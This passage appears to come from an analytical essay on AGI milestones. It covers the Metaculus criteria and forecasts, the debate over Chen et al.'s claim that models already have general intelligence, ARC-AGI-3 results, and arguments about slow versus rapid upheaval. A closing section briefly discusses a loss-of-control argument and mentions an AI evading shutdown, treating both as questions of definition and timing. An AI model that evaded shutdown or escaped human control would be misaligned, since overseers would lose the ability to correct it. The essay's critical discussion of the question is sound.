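GPT-4 passed the SAT requirement most comfortably, scoring 700 when it needed 600. But OpenAI gave GPT-4 images only for the questions that needed them, and outsiders can't check how many SAT papers it had seen in training.

The Turing criterion has become hard to apply because the Loebner Prize no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the organisers ran the contest once more after 2018, without judges, and then ended it. Nobody ever won the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 as "ambiguous".

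Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because the Loebner judges used to ask questions like Winograd schemas. GPT-4.5's success probably doesn't count, since the San Diego interrogators mostly asked about the witness's day. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considered this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. When Metaculus's *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed to new predictions, the median prediction from 791 forecasters was 60%.

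The Atari game now looks like the exception among the criteria. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of them, according to Blockchain News. A stricter question about the game, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than half an hour of play and was still open in November 2025. This may be partly because companies gain little from beating a 1980s game. By September 2026 a language model could learn unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer moves than most people need, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps.

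No machine has formally met the combined milestone, although models have met at least two of its four parts in substance. It therefore does not belong among the milestones that machines passed without consequence.

### What the forecasters expected to follow

Metaculus later retitled the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, removing the reference to AGI, and a separate question covers "general" AI. The original text had already described its definition as a somewhat lower bar than parity with people. But the title changed before any system had met the criteria, which is a sign that people had stopped believing the four tests together were sufficient.

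The medians below come from three dates. The first is approximate, since only the number of forecasters suggests when it applied.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI | From weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About late 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 42.2 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months |

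In later Metaculus figures, the expected date for weakly general AI moved eight months later and then nearly ten months earlier, ending almost where it began. By then, the expected wait had shrunk from about three years to about one. Forecasters had been too hopeful before, giving a one-in-four chance in 2023 that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024.

In the latest forecasts on Metaculus, the gap between the second and third columns is a little over three years. The forecasters therefore treat passing the four tests as a sign that general intelligence is coming, rather than proof that it has arrived. They also say how long the wait should be, so events can prove them wrong. Another group of 41 Metaculus users expected a shorter wait. In October 2025, they forecast an AGI about 1.33 years after a machine passed the silver-medal test.

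The forecasts don't fit together well. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the expected date of general AI. The earlier forecasts have the same problem, since adding 42.2 months to October 2027 gives spring 2031, more than a year before the July 2032 date for general AI. Adding medians is a rough method, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence (357, against about 1,900 for general AI). But a system can hardly be far better than the best people at nearly everything before it is about as good as an ordinary person. Either the smaller group is much more optimistic, or people mean different things by these terms from one question to the next.

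The forecasters were also very unsure. The middle half of their predictions for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence ran from under nine months to almost ten years. If weakly general AI arrives and nothing dramatic happens for five years, that will be well within this range.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that this waiting is misguided because language models already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

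Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim earlier. It compared language models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but could already run any kind of program. The comparison treats generality as the range of tasks a machine can attempt, separate from how well it does them. A machine could therefore be general and still do most tasks poorly, but most people mean more than that by general intelligence.

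Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and require both breadth across subjects and real competence within them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them admitting that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases are enough to judge by. For example, people have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

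Chen and colleagues use an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a rash, a fever and a stiff neck makes the same kind of inference when she looks for the illness that would best account for all three. We infer that other people are intelligent from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

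Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They didn't think general intelligence required the third, since hardly anyone reaches it and we don't doubt that the rest of us are intelligent.

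There is now some evidence for the third level as well, at least in mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The machine didn't make this discovery alone, but the proof is far beyond anything the classic tests demanded.

This is a better argument than step 2 because it doesn't depend on any one test. A weakness in the Turing test barely weakens the evidence from olympiad problems. The argument also implies that the Turing test supplies only the weakest part of the evidence, so when GPT-4.5 passed it in early 2025, the case for general intelligence had to rest on what else models could do then.

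Chen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing models with people. Models make things up, but people also confidently assert false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on moving his limbs. To the objection that models don't form their own goals, they reply that the oracle at Delphi would have counted as intelligent if it had answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when asked.

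### What the critics replied

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objected to treating people and machines alike. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Engineers have likewise spent years building machines to produce the sort of text that intelligent people write. Maudlin argued that taking this into account isn't bias, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information.

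Maudlin is right about that, and the Oxford medical trial supports him. The models in the trial could name a relevant illness nearly every time, but they still gave their users little help. We therefore need more evidence from a machine than from a person before we can safely draw the same conclusion.

But a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, so suspicion is a reason for harder tests. Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether a machine that works quite differently from a person could ever count as intelligent because of its performance, he said no, because a large enough look-up table, which is Block's imaginary machine, would perform just as well. Maudlin dismisses the objection that such a table would be larger than the universe, and says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller. That reply assumes that language models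 are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, arguing that only people are truly black boxes. We don't fully understand how the mind produces human behaviour, so we have to appeal to intelligence to explain it. But we do know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next token. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do without appealing to intelligence.

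This seems to me the weaker of the two objections, because an explanation at one level doesn't rule out another. — 

A full account of Deep Blue's electrical signals would explain every move it made, but it would still be true that the program took a rook because it had found a forced win. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't explain why it gets one proof right and another wrong. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci would accept machine intelligence only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. By that standard, people would not count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day understood the brain completely.

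Other critics focused on the definition. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it bias to require a human ability such as controlling a body. The word "almost" in their definition allows a system to lack some human abilities, but they need to say which ones and why. Will Conner made a similar complaint about goals. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and thinks Chen and colleagues dismiss this too quickly by citing the oracle at Delphi.

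One commenter observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly which areas she knows least about, and that her errors would probably fall there. He thought nobody could predict where a language model's errors would fall. If he is right, comparing the error rates of people and models misses an important difference, since a colleague who knows her limits is much easier to work with than one who doesn't.

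*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, questions whether the dispute is about anything definite. It objects that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction robots. It also describes human intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. The claim that machines have it would then be true in one sense and false in another. This is the most useful of the replies, because it explains how careful people can agree on what the models do and disagree about whether they have general intelligence.

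### Skill, and how quickly a system acquires it

Critics often point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would say that the two are equally *skilled*, but that the one who took a year is probably more intelligent.

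Chollet argues that a high score on a task shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training on that task, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, passing a bar examination after training on a large share of the world's legal writing is very weak evidence of general intelligence.

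Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI series, use puzzles that are new to the system. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

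(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio punishes systems that try everything until something works.

| Reported | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
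|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March results are the strongest evidence against step 2. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, although it was newer than GPT-4, which had passed the bar exam, and GPT-4.5, which had passed the three-party Turing test. The harsh scoring exaggerates the gap between people and models, but ordinary people could learn these games and the models mostly could not. So systems could talk like a person and answer bar exam questions while being very bad at learning something simple and new.

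A test with Duke University illustrates Chollet's distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it was prepared for, using software people had written for the purpose, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

The set-up partly caused the low scores. The official software at first threw away the reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI got 38.3% by letting it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that such settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. That seems right, since people remember their earlier thinking as they play a game. The right-hand column is therefore probably the fairer comparison with people, though the standard column is better for comparing different companies'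 models.

By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. If intelligence means learning efficiently, the important change happened in 2026, after machines had passed the older tests.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that companies trained their models for games of this kind. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are what one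 would expect if Anthropic had trained on such games, but they don't show that it did.

Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 give another reason for caution. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard. A year earlier, a score of 24.03% had won the competition. The model is a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, and nobody would expect it to hold a conversation or plead a case. Chollet's puzzles are harder to prepare for than a bar examination, but a narrow program can still do fairly well on them, much as Deep Blue did at chess.

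ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. It counts moves in the game, but not the computation between moves or the vast amount of material the model learned from beforehand. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's standard run. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Uneven ability at work

A person who learned unfamiliar games this quickly would probably do well in an office job too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether the same is true of models by giving six of them tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two had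 roughly tied on Epoch's index of general capability.

The models had faults that exams hardly test for. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An exam candidate doesn't have to decide which of forty results matters, or whether to throw away a draft and start again, because the examiner has already divided the work into questions.

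But Epoch's standard is high. Most adults couldn't do its researchers' work either, and nobody concludes that those adults lack general intelligence. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. So the test is poor evidence that models are less capable than the ordinary person, and better evidence that their abilities are uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning, but then fell well short on work that its scores elsewhere suggested it could do. The tasks also come from a single organisation, so they are a small sample of office work.

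Mollick reached a similar verdict after trying Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and concludes that the model is "almost" there. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions, and it wrote six playable games on the first attempt. But he also found important areas where it fell well behind people, and these gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

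His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs. Under the broader definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work, the same model would be much further from qualifying. By late 2026 the best models could handle a wide range of unfamiliar, self-contained problems at least as well as an ordinary person. Whether that amounts to general intelligence depends on how much weight one gives to the parts of a job that are not self-contained problems.

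### Why passing a test persuades so few people

By 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander had noticed that people kept naming things that would convince them a machine was intelligent, then remained unconvinced when a machine did them. His example in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* is a program from the Japanese company Sakana that writes scientific papers. Experts found the papers trivial and sometimes partly invented. Alexander expected that a later version would write a paper that met a real journal's standards, and that this would change nobody's mind. He wondered whether people would be more impressed by one system that could handle poetry, chess, mathematics and music, then suspected that such a system already existed and he hadn't kept track.

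He offers three explanations and accepts all of them. A single achievement, examined closely, tends to look like a mere trick. Many achievements together make the doubters seem to be changing their criteria after each success. When he considers the whole history, he leans towards the view that "intelligence" was never a distinct thing, and that any intelligence looks like search, statistics or pattern matching once we understand how it works.

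If machines pass these tests because mimicry is easier than expected, their success should disappear when the task changes a little. There is good evidence of this for some tests. Scores fell when researchers reworded pronoun questions, and Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game with an unfamiliar combination of rules. But mimicry doesn't explain the mathematics of 2026 well, because a machine can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The most informative tests would use problems written after a model's training, in a format its developers had never seen.

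If people simply refuse to credit machines, we should expect them to judge the same work differently when they believe a machine produced it. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same proof or legal memo, telling only one group that it came from a machine, and asking both how much understanding it shows. It would also count as refusal if critics abandoned a standard they had set without finding fault with how the machine met it, for example if they demanded a revolutionary discovery, got one, and then asked for something else. Chess and the pronoun tests are not good examples, because in both cases the critics had sound reasons to reconsider.

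Alexander's preferred explanation, that **intelligence dissolves on inspection**, should apply to people too. If neuroscientists could trace how somebody works out that a trophy is too big for a suitcase, the process should look as dull as a language model's. Nobody knows enough about the brain to check. If people still called the process intelligent, that would suggest they had been judging machines by a different standard.

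*Turing cycles* offers the related idea that intelligence is a tangle of abilities, which is easier to test now. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single measure of human intelligence is somewhat useful. If the same were true of models, across real work as well as benchmarks, it would make sense to treat their general intelligence as one thing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on Epoch's index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work tasks, which is a small piece of evidence against this. Two models are far too few to settle the question, but Epoch could test many more on the same tasks.

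## Does general intelligence bring upheaval?

Even if every critic agreed that language models have general intelligence, large effects might still take decades to arrive. Step 3 of the argument is a claim about how quickly societies change once such a machine exists, and test scores can't show how quickly that will happen.

GPT-4 passed the bar examination in March 2023. By March 2025 no upheaval had followed in public belief, work, AI research or human control over machines. Anyone who had accepted the whole argument then had to reject step 2, reject step 3, or say that "soon" means longer than two years. The lack of upheaval fits any of these explanations or a combination of them. For example, GPT-4 might have had only part of what people mean by general intelligence and also needed more time to affect anything. Choosing between the explanations requires a theory of how a capable machine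 changes the world.

### Slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics who called human examinations meaningless for bots, make the fullest case for gradual change. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI Snake Oil, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project reached a real milestone because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb soon helped to end a war. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor so quick to have an effect. If AGI is so momentous, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? When they wrote, some commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw only a modest improvement.

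They had set out the mechanism a month earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. A new ability has to pass through several stages before it has large effects:

1. Invention: researchers develop a better method or model.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into products, such as a code editor that lets programmers check what the model wrote.
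3. Early adoption: people learn to use the products.
4. Adaptation: organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

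The need for real-world testing is another limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could safely put only a few more cars on the road at each round of improvement. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related difficulty in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: people may not want a system tested on them while its faults are still being fixed.

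Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish access to AI from use of it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Software is the hardest case for their view, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan accepts that AI now writes most code, but says that employment of software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the time for writing code to nothing, the other two-thirds of the work would remain, so an engineer could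 finish at most 50% more projects. In practice, he says, the other parts have grown to fill the time saved.

The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that AI might learn those parts too, and that companies designed around AI from the start might need much less human judgement. Narayanan's answer relies partly on accountability, because somebody has to take responsibility when software fails, however capable the model is. But one person can take responsibility for a lot of software, so accountability alone doesn't guarantee that employment won't fall.

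### Careful and aggressive users

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, thinks Kapoor and Narayanan have studied the wrong users. Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed to tools that predict crime or sepsis, most of which still use decades-old statistical methods because mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone.

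The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. The figures differ so much that the two surveys probably counted different things, and neither measured how often a patient's treatment changed.

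Slow early effects are also weak evidence that later effects will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A language model can help write the software that connects it to a company's records, while electricity couldn't help engineers rewire a factory. That should shorten some of the delays, but not those caused by regulators or cautious patients.

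Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change their minds about the theory, because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. This is consistent, but it means that changes in the world must be able to count as evidence against the theory. When members of the AI Futures Project asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. By December 2026, that prediction had held up well for most people's jobs and badly for research mathematics.

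They concede one important exception in AI Snake Oil, writing that if AI could improve itself without limit, there might be some sudden effects even if wider adoption remained slow. In a footnote to their later guide, they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI can do this.

### The milestone that "whooshed by"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered a more casual explanation: people adapt. In a 2024 interview covered in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, he predicted that AGI would arrive within five years and change society "surprisingly little". He cited the Turing test as a precedent, saying that five years earlier people would have denied that computers were about to pass it, yet computers passed and life went on.

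On a later podcast, Altman applied the same idea to AGI itself. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed that people agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, though he said it would in the long term. He wanted to discuss superintelligence instead, and suggested that a system would qualify if it could do a better job as US president, head of a company or director of a large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help.

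Adaptation can mean that people stop being surprised. A chatbot that astonished its users in 2023 was ordinary by 2025, so a lack of excitement is weak evidence that the effects were small. Adaptation can also mean that workers change what they do, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe when they call humans "a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it can't yet do, much as the Danish workers spent the time they saved on other tasks. This movement explains steady employment fairly well, but only while such tasks remain and people have time to move to them.

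Altman's remarks are poor evidence about general intelligence, however, because he also admitted that nobody had defined AGI. If what he called AGI lacked important human abilities, its small effect doesn't show what a machine with those abilities would do. Altman also has reasons to say that OpenAI has reached AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, since some of their value may depend on having promised it.

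He did not predict lasting calm either. In the 2024 interview he expected an "unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself" within five years, including new discoveries about AI. The AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use in speeding up AI research, a point on which he agrees with the people who expect upheaval.

### A higher threshold

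The AI Futures Project expects upheaval to begin when AI can do AI research. Conversational skill or legal knowledge makes a model useful, but the ability to design better models could set off the intelligence explosion Good described, through what researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would hardly delay the explosion, because AI companies face few regulations on their own research and already know how to use the tools.

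In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather employ only AIs as researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without giving them AI. On 10 November 2026, all of them forecast that the first one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

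Their main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so if AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November was less than 4%.

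They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
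| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the simpler methods ignore the possibility that AI will speed up research further, which would make their dates too late. The full model includes that possibility, but its date moves later when Lifland and colleagues also require the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because several depend on data from a single company.

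The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. By January 2026, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little in August, and the large revision came in November.

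Forecast dates that move by years within months are very uncertain, even the latest. Forecasters should update when the evidence changes, and this group publishes each revision. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees the change was in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How far AI is from doing the research

The best evidence that the threshold is still some way off comes from attempts to have AI do research alone. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Those researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents proposed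 some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, left more than half of their budget for using models unspent, and answered criticism by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided some of these problems by measuring results. They tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The test covered a single technique, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

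OpenAI's own figures are mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests a reason such failures might persist. He argues that human scientists keep forming new hunches as they experiment, while a language model's capacity to learn new patterns falls sharply once its training ends. If he is right, developers may have to redesign the models, not just enlarge them. Models' quick learning on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 weakens his argument somewhat, because they could work out a new game and take notes on it, but six days of research require much more than a short game does.

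These results don't contradict METR's finding, because the speed-up at Anthropic came mostly from people using AI as an assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Tests of public models may also underestimate Anthropic's unreleased ones.

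Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The figures cover different periods, and people may exaggerate how much a tool helps them. But if the staff were even roughly right, most of their extra productivity did not speed up progress, perhaps because experiments still had to wait for computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan would predict such a gap, and it appeared in a company with strong reasons to adopt AI quickly.

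Outsiders can't easily check any of this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points and that Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted this limitation because the redacted details might have shown competitors how to go faster.

### How much two calm years should change anyone's mind

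Someone who takes all these views seriously can use Bayes' rule to work out how much two calm years should change their mind. For each view, they multiply its prior, the probability they gave it beforehand, by the chance of two calm years if it were true. They then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

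| View | Prior | Chance of two calm years | Prior × chance | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing these tests is enough for fast upheaval | 30% | 20% | 0.060 | 8% |
| Upheaval needs a higher threshold | 35% | 95% | 0.3325 | 46% |
| Change is gradual | 35% | 95% | 0.3325 | 46% |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.725 | 100% |

The view that these tests are enough falls from 30% to 8%, because the calm was unlikely if that view was true. Even someone who started 60% sure of it, and divided the rest equally between the other two views, would end at 24%. Those two remain equally likely because the calm was equally likely under both. The quiet years therefore neither prove Kapoor and Narayanan right nor refute the AI Futures Project.

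The result depends on what "fast" means. Suppose somebody thinks the tests are enough but expects upheaval to take five or ten years, and so gives two calm years a 70% chance. With the original priors, the probability of that view falls only from 30% to 24%. This is the explanation that more time is needed, and it loses little probability because it makes a weaker prediction. Every further calm year still counts against it, unless its supporters move the date again.

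### Evidence that would separate the remaining views

To tell gradual change from a higher threshold, we need observations that are much more likely under one view than the other. METR's estimate may be one. If a large AI-driven speed-up in AI research was twice as likely under the higher-threshold view, seeing one moves the odds for that view from even to 2 to 1. The AI Futures Project had itself given such an early speed-up less than a 4% chance, but since only the ratio of the probabilities affects the odds, this doesn't matter if people who expected gradual change would have given it 2%.

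Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the ratio is close to 1, because they claim that effects will be slow even if research becomes arbitrarily fast. Evidence about research speed can refute that claim only when combined with evidence about what happens outside the laboratory. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan accordingly separates the stages from invention to adaptation and warns that a model's score doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

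| What to watch | Favours gradual change | Favours a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI research as people do less of it | Progress settles at the pace of experiments and computing power | Progress keeps accelerating |
| Jobs and output after a large jump in ability | They change over decades | They change within a year or two |
| Working hours in which people use AI | A slow rise, even where everyone has access | A steep rise, as AI takes over whole jobs |
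| Predicting elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests | Trained people keep up with AI | AI clearly outperforms them |

Kapoor and Narayanan chose the last row themselves as a prediction that could prove them wrong. It is the most convenient of the four because researchers can run the comparison now. The second row is the most important, but it can't settle the question until the jump has happened. If AI took over AI research in 2027, normal employment in 2032 would be strong evidence against the higher-threshold view, but it would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan if most office jobs disappeared within eighteen months.

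### Two meanings of AGI

Some arguments for imminent danger get their date from one definition of AGI and their danger from another. A typical example runs:

1. Forecasters expect AGI in 2027.
2. AGI will outperform people at everything, so people may be unable to control it.
3. So people may lose control in 2027.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the forecast in the first line is about a system that passes a set of tests. For example, none of the four criteria in the Metaculus question that once had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title involves running a company or evading a shutdown.

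The argument becomes valid with an added premise about how long it takes to get from the tested system to the dangerous one. Metaculus users' median date for the tested system was September 2027. Adding the middle half of their estimates of the wait from there to superintelligence gives a date between mid-2028 and 2037, and a quarter of the forecasters expected an even longer wait. This version of the argument is much less alarming than one that ends in 2027.

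The same mistake can produce false comfort. If "AGI" means a system that passed tests or impressed Altman, the fact that it arrived and changed little doesn't show that people were wrong to fear a system that could outperform them at everything.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, which nobody can check in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether we let it experiment on patients. It is easy to check whether a system meets a definition based on tests, but we can learn little from the results about its effects.

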